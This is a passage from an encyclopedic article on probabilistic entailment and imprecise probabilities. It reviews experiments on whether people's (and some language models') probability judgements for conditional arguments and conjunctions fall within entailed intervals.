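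In this case, asking directly about "blue or yellow" solves the problem. But even the intervals for all sentences together can lose information. Suppose tonight will be rainy, snowy or dry, and the only premise is that rain is at least as probable as snow. Then the probability of snow is between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of "rainy or dry" is between 0.5 and 1. Every other sentence about tonight's weather can have any probability from 0 to 1, unless it is a contradiction or always true. The probabilities 0.1 for rain, 0.4 for snow and 0.5 for dry weather fit all these intervals but violate the premise.

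The full content of the premises is therefore the set of models, and an entailed interval gives the range of one probability over that set. We can also compute the range of a combination of probabilities. In the weather example, P(rain) − P(snow) ranges from 0 to 1, which recovers the premise. As with chains of inference rules, it is safest to keep the original premises and compute each new interval from them.

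### Natural extension and other readings of the premises

Natural extension, in Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, is closely related to the entailed interval. It starts with the prices someone is willing to pay for tickets, without assuming that the person would also sell at those prices. It then finds the highest price the person is already committed to paying for a new ticket.

Suppose someone will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains (A), and $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if the material conditional "if it rains, it floods" (A→B) is true. Buying both never turns out better than buying a $1 flood ticket for $0.50, so the person should be willing to pay $0.50 for the flood ticket, which corresponds to the lower end of the entailed interval, 0.5. The person hasn't agreed to sell at these prices, so we know only that P(A) is at least 0.7 and P(A→B) is at least 0.8. The upper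 end for a flood is therefore 1 instead of 0.8.

Natural extension also covers tickets with other payoffs, such as one that pays $1 if it rains and costs its holder $1 if it snows. If rain is at least as probable as snow, this ticket is worth at least $0, so the theory can express the link between the two probabilities that the intervals for single sentences lost.

Haenni and colleagues use the term for networks whose tables contain ranges of probabilities. In these networks, natural extension keeps every distribution that fits the tables and adds no independence assumptions. If P(A) is between 0.3 and 0.7 and P(B) is between 0 and 0.5, the probability of "A and B" can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If we also assume that A and B are independent, the maximum falls to 0.35.

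In their general scheme, the entailed interval is one of several answers to the question of what set of probabilities to attach to a conclusion, given the sets attached to its premises. The answer depends on what the numbers mean. In one alternative, they are the probabilities that independent sources are competent. If a source is competent, its statement is true, and if it isn't, we learn nothing from it. In the rain example, the statements prove that the street floods only if both sources are competent, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. They never prove that it doesn't flood, so the range for the probability of flooding is 0.56 to 1.

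| Reading of 0.7 and 0.8 | Result for a flood |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the sentences, keeping all models | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Probabilities of the sentences, choosing the most even model | 0.65 |
| Probabilities that two independent sources are competent | 0.56 to 1 |

Haenni and colleagues also point out that keeping all the models makes it harder to speed up calculation. Networks make calculation faster mainly by using independence assumptions, and the standard definition of entailment can't justify any because it isn't tied to a particular subject. Anyone who wants the narrower ranges and faster calculations has to state those assumptions as premises.

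## Do people's probability judgements fall inside these ranges?

For simple arguments, people's probability judgements usually fall inside the entailed interval, and more often than random answers would. Arguments with negations are harder, and people do worse than chance on some stories that make an unlikely combination sound plausible. Older reasoning experiments told participants to assume that the premises were true and asked only whether the conclusion had to follow. Newer experiments ask for probabilities, which psychologists can compare with the interval.

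### Scoring an answer

In a typical test, participants give a probability for each premise and for the conclusion. The experimenter calculates the entailed interval from each participant's premise probabilities and checks whether that participant's probability for the conclusion lies inside it.

In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, Evans, Thompson and Over (2015) used everyday conditionals, such as the claim that skin cancer will become less common if more people use sunscreen. Suppose a participant gives this conditional a probability of 0.8 and thinks the probability that more people will use sunscreen is 0.5. If the 0.8 is a conditional probability, the probability that skin cancer will become less common must be between 0.4 and 0.9.

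A random number between 0 and 1 would land in that interval half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning. If the second premise had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the interval would run from 0.72 to 0.82, and a random number would land there only 10% of the time. Evans and colleagues therefore give 1 point for an answer inside the interval and 0 for one outside, then subtract the interval's width, so that random answers score 0 on average. A correct answer scores 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

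This correction assumes that people who guess are equally likely to pick any number, which *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015) calls a simplification. Someone who always answered 50% would be right every time in the first case. In modus ponens, which infers B from "if A, then B" and A, someone could also be right every time by repeating the conditional's probability. It always lies inside the interval, because B could be just as probable without A as with it. A high score for modus ponens therefore doesn't prove that people combined the two premises.

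### How people read "if"

The score also depends on what "if" means. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to "if A, then B", 0.9 to A and 0.7 to B. When "if" is read as the material conditional, the probability of B must be between 0.7 and 0.8, so 0.7 is just inside the range. When 0.8 is read as the probability of B given A, the range is 0.72 to 0.82, so 0.7 is outside it.

Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014), in *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, asked 30 people, most of them students in Freiburg, about everyday conditionals such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". Participants gave a probability for the conditional itself and for several related statements. The table shows how closely these were correlated with the conditional's probability:

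| Statement | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Italy leaves, supposing that Greece leaves | 0.84 |
| Greece and Italy both leave | 0.61 |
| Greece doesn't leave or Italy leaves (the material conditional) | 0.09 |

When the analysis included all these statements at once, only the first helped to predict the conditional's probability.

Cruz and colleagues tested the question differently, using the inference from "A or B" to "if not A, then B" with 871 people online. If "if" is the material conditional, the two sentences are true in exactly the same cases, so they must have the same probability. But the conditional probability of B given not-A can be much lower than the probability of "A or B". For example, if you are confident that your bicycle is outside your apartment in Paris, you should be at least as confident that it is there or in Timbuktu. But you wouldn't expect it to be in Timbuktu if it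 weren't outside your apartment. When participants gave the two sentences different probabilities, they gave the "if" sentence the lower one more often than chance would predict.

Both results favour the conditional probability, at least for everyday statements in which A has some connection with B. Evans and colleagues note that most people, but not all, read "if" this way. The tests below compare everyone's answers with the interval for conditional probabilities, so some people counted as inconsistent may simply read "if" differently.

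### Modus ponens and three harder arguments

Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007), in *Human reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, gave participants the premises' probabilities and let them answer with an interval. In one task, participants were told that 70% of the skiers in a cable car wear red caps and 90% of the sportsmen in the car are skiers, and were asked how many of the sportsmen wear red caps. The answer must be between 63% and 73%. Of 30 students, 22 gave an interval inside this range, allowing an error of five percentage points at each end. Two random percentages would both fall within that wider range about 4% of the time.

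When the share of skiers dropped from 90% to 50%, these students' average lower limit fell from 62% to 43% and their average upper limit fell from 69% to 55%, so they were not just repeating the 70%.

Another 30 students worked on denying the antecedent, which infers "not B" from "if A, then B" and "not A". In the tasks with uncertain premises, 57% of the answers fell inside the interval, compared with 85% for modus ponens. For one of these tasks, Pfeifer and Kleiter print a lower end of 20%, but their formula gives 24%, so the 57% may be slightly too high. When both premises are certain, the conclusion can have any probability, and 14 students correctly answered with the full range. Another 14 gave a single number, either 0% or 100%.

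Singmann and colleagues tested two more arguments: modus tollens, which infers "not A" from "if A, then B" and "not B", and affirming the consequent, which infers A from "if A, then B" and B. Each participant judged one argument of each kind, using premises they had rated themselves:

| Argument | Answers inside the interval | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 87% | 45% |
| Denying the antecedent | 60% | 46% |
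| Affirming the consequent | 60% | 58% |
| Modus tollens | 63% | 65% |

People seem to do about equally well on the last three arguments without the correction, but with it, only their performance on modus ponens is clearly above chance. The result for denying the antecedent became statistically significant only when Singmann and colleagues widened the intervals by 5 or 10 points at each end.

Evans and colleagues gave 48 statements about cause and effect to 46 students in Saskatchewan. When the students saw the premises and conclusion together, they did better than chance on every argument except modus tollens, where they did worse. Negation may be part of the problem. The students gave events an average probability of 0.52 and the negations of those events 0.39, which add up to 0.91 instead of 1. Earlier research reviewed in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that the two add up to about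 1. Modus tollens and denying the antecedent both contain negations, so the students' numbers were already inconsistent before they drew any conclusion. But only modus tollens fell below chance, and Evans and colleagues say they can't explain why.

Later experiments gave more favourable results for modus tollens. Cruz de Echeverria Loebell (2018), in *On the role of deduction in reasoning from uncertain premises*, points out that wide intervals make it hard to detect better-than-chance reasoning. Some of the thesis's ten experiments therefore asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conclusion could have a particular probability, so that guessing would be right half the time for every argument. Six experiments included both modus ponens and modus tollens. People's answers were above chance for modus ponens in all six, and for modus tollens in nearly every condition, although by a smaller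 margin.

The other two arguments remained difficult. Answers were above chance in one of five experiments for affirming the consequent, and in two of six for denying the antecedent. Participants may have taken "if A, then B" to also mean "if B, then A". In one experiment, the same answers were at chance when scored on the usual reading but above chance when scored on this two-way reading.

In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues found that for most of these arguments, people's judgements fell inside the interval more often than expected by chance. This held whether or not the premises were believable, even though people tend to accept conclusions they already believe. When judgements fell outside the interval, it was mostly because people had too little confidence in conclusions from premises they found hard to believe.

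### Judging statements together or apart

Half of the students in Saskatchewan rated the same conditionals and events one at a time, in random order, without seeing the arguments. Their answers were inside the interval 51% of the time, compared with 62% for the students who saw premises and conclusion together. After the correction for chance, the scores were 0.02 and 0.09, so the separate judgements were barely better than random overall.

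Seeing the statements together may help people reason from one to the next, but Evans and colleagues note that it could just give the statements a shared context. The 87% for modus ponens comes from the study by Singmann and colleagues, in which participants even saw the probabilities they had given the premises while they judged the conclusion.

For simpler arguments, such as "A, therefore A or B", Cruz and colleagues found that it made no difference whether people saw the statements together or apart. Judgements fell inside the range more often than chance in both cases, possibly because two statements are easier to keep consistent than three. Cruz de Echeverria Loebell later found that most separate judgements were above chance even for arguments with two premises. Presenting the statements together helped mainly in the few cases where separate judgements were not above chance, and giving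 people something else to remember at the same time had little effect.

### Linda and the conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" to be more probable than A. The best-known example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's story about Linda, which *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* reproduces. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Many people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because she is a bank teller in every world where she is both.

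Cruz and colleagues tested 48 students in France and found that laying out the argument made no significant difference to how often they made the mistake. Half of the students saw "Linda is a feminist and a banker" as a premise, with "Linda is a banker" as the conclusion. If the premise has a probability of 0.4, the conclusion's must be between 0.4 and 1, so a random answer would be right 60% of the time. The students did worse than chance on this argument, but better than chance when the conclusion fitted Linda's description.

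The fallacy is much less common with other material. *Deductive Schemas with Uncertain Premises Using Qualitative Probability Expressions* reports that at most 20% of participants committed it. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005), in *Coherence and nonmonotonicity in human reasoning*, also found that people's judgements agreed fairly well with the exact intervals for the And and Or rules of System P. So Linda's story is a poor guide to how people usually handle "and", though the mistake is hard to correct when it occurs.

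### How exact are these probabilities?

A person who answers 0.70 when the interval starts at 0.72 may be imprecise rather than confused. Cruz de Echeverria Loebell found that allowing an extra five percentage points at each end of the interval improved the corrected scores mainly for arguments whose conclusion can have only one probability. Allowing ten points did not improve them further.

Studies that give probabilities in words instead of numbers have had mixed results. *Deductive Schemas* used phrases such as "the chances are high", and 60% to 80% of participants drew consistent conclusions from uncertain premises, depending on the argument. But in a pilot for *A Study on the Sufficient Conditional and the Necessary Conditional*, most participants were confused when both premises had verbal probabilities, and they answered mainly at random.

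*Reasoning beyond clicks* suggests that rating scales also prompt people to express doubts they would not otherwise mention. When people wrote their conclusions in their own words, about a third of those conclusions were certain. If scales do have this effect, the usual tests may tell us more about how well people handle probabilities when asked for them than about how often they reason with probabilities unprompted.

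### Language models

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers combined GPT-4's probability judgements into sums that should equal 0, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The sums differed from 0 systematically, in much the same way as sums of people's judgements do.

Newer language models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested for it with 50 items in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never committed it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Choosing both probabilities at random would produce the fallacy half the time.

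The law of total probability is a harder test:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

Modus ponens doesn't specify P(B|not A), so its conclusion has a range. In this test the system must also give P(B|not A), so only one value of P(B) is consistent with its other answers, and a guess would almost never match it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this test to seven frontier language models and found that their consistency varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent inconsistency occurred only on particular questions and was unrelated to how long the systems reasoned.

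*JevBench* (2026) uses the Boole–Fréchet bounds for "and" and "or" to test AI systems that give probabilities for decisions. Its bounds for "at least two of these sentences are true" are looser than they could be. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its upper bound is 0.7, while the entailed interval ends at 0.5, so an inconsistent answer of 0.6 would pass this check.

A system's written answers may also understate how well it can judge probabilities. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent probabilities from language models' internal representations. Some of this coherence comes from the method, which imposes the probability axioms. But the paper also describes the recovered judgements as more accurate, which the axioms alone would not guarantee.

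### Consistent answers can be wrong

Probability judgements can fall inside the entailed interval and still be inaccurate. Suppose someone who lives in a desert judges every night that the probability of rain is 0.9, the probability of a flood if it rains is 0.9, and the overall probability of a flood is 0.85. The last judgement is inside the entailed interval, which runs from 0.81 to 0.91, but this person will expect a flood on hundreds of nights when it doesn't rain.

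When answers are inconsistent, however, at least one must be wrong, although we can't tell which. Frequencies counted over the same nights always fit some probability distribution, so judgements that fit none can't all match them. This may help explain why *Latent Coherence* found that persistent inconsistency was a sign of error about the facts.

Neither kind of result determines what a probabilistic logic should compute. People's trouble with modus tollens doesn't make its interval wrong, just as mistakes in multiplication don't change the correct product. The findings about "if" are more useful to a logician, because they help translate what people say into premises. Someone who says "if it rains, the street will probably flood" most likely means a conditional probability, so treating the sentence as a material conditional would give the wrong interval.

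People also often give one number where the premises allow a range. In the cable-car tasks with uncertain premises, between 50% and 60% of the answers for modus ponens and its negated version were single numbers, although the form asked for a lower and an upper limit. In Cruz de Echeverria Loebell's thesis, the answers stayed close to the interval when it was narrow. When it was wide, they were sometimes spread evenly and sometimes bunched towards one end. The proposed explanation is that people first try to stay inside the interval, then sometimes use what else they know to narrow it.
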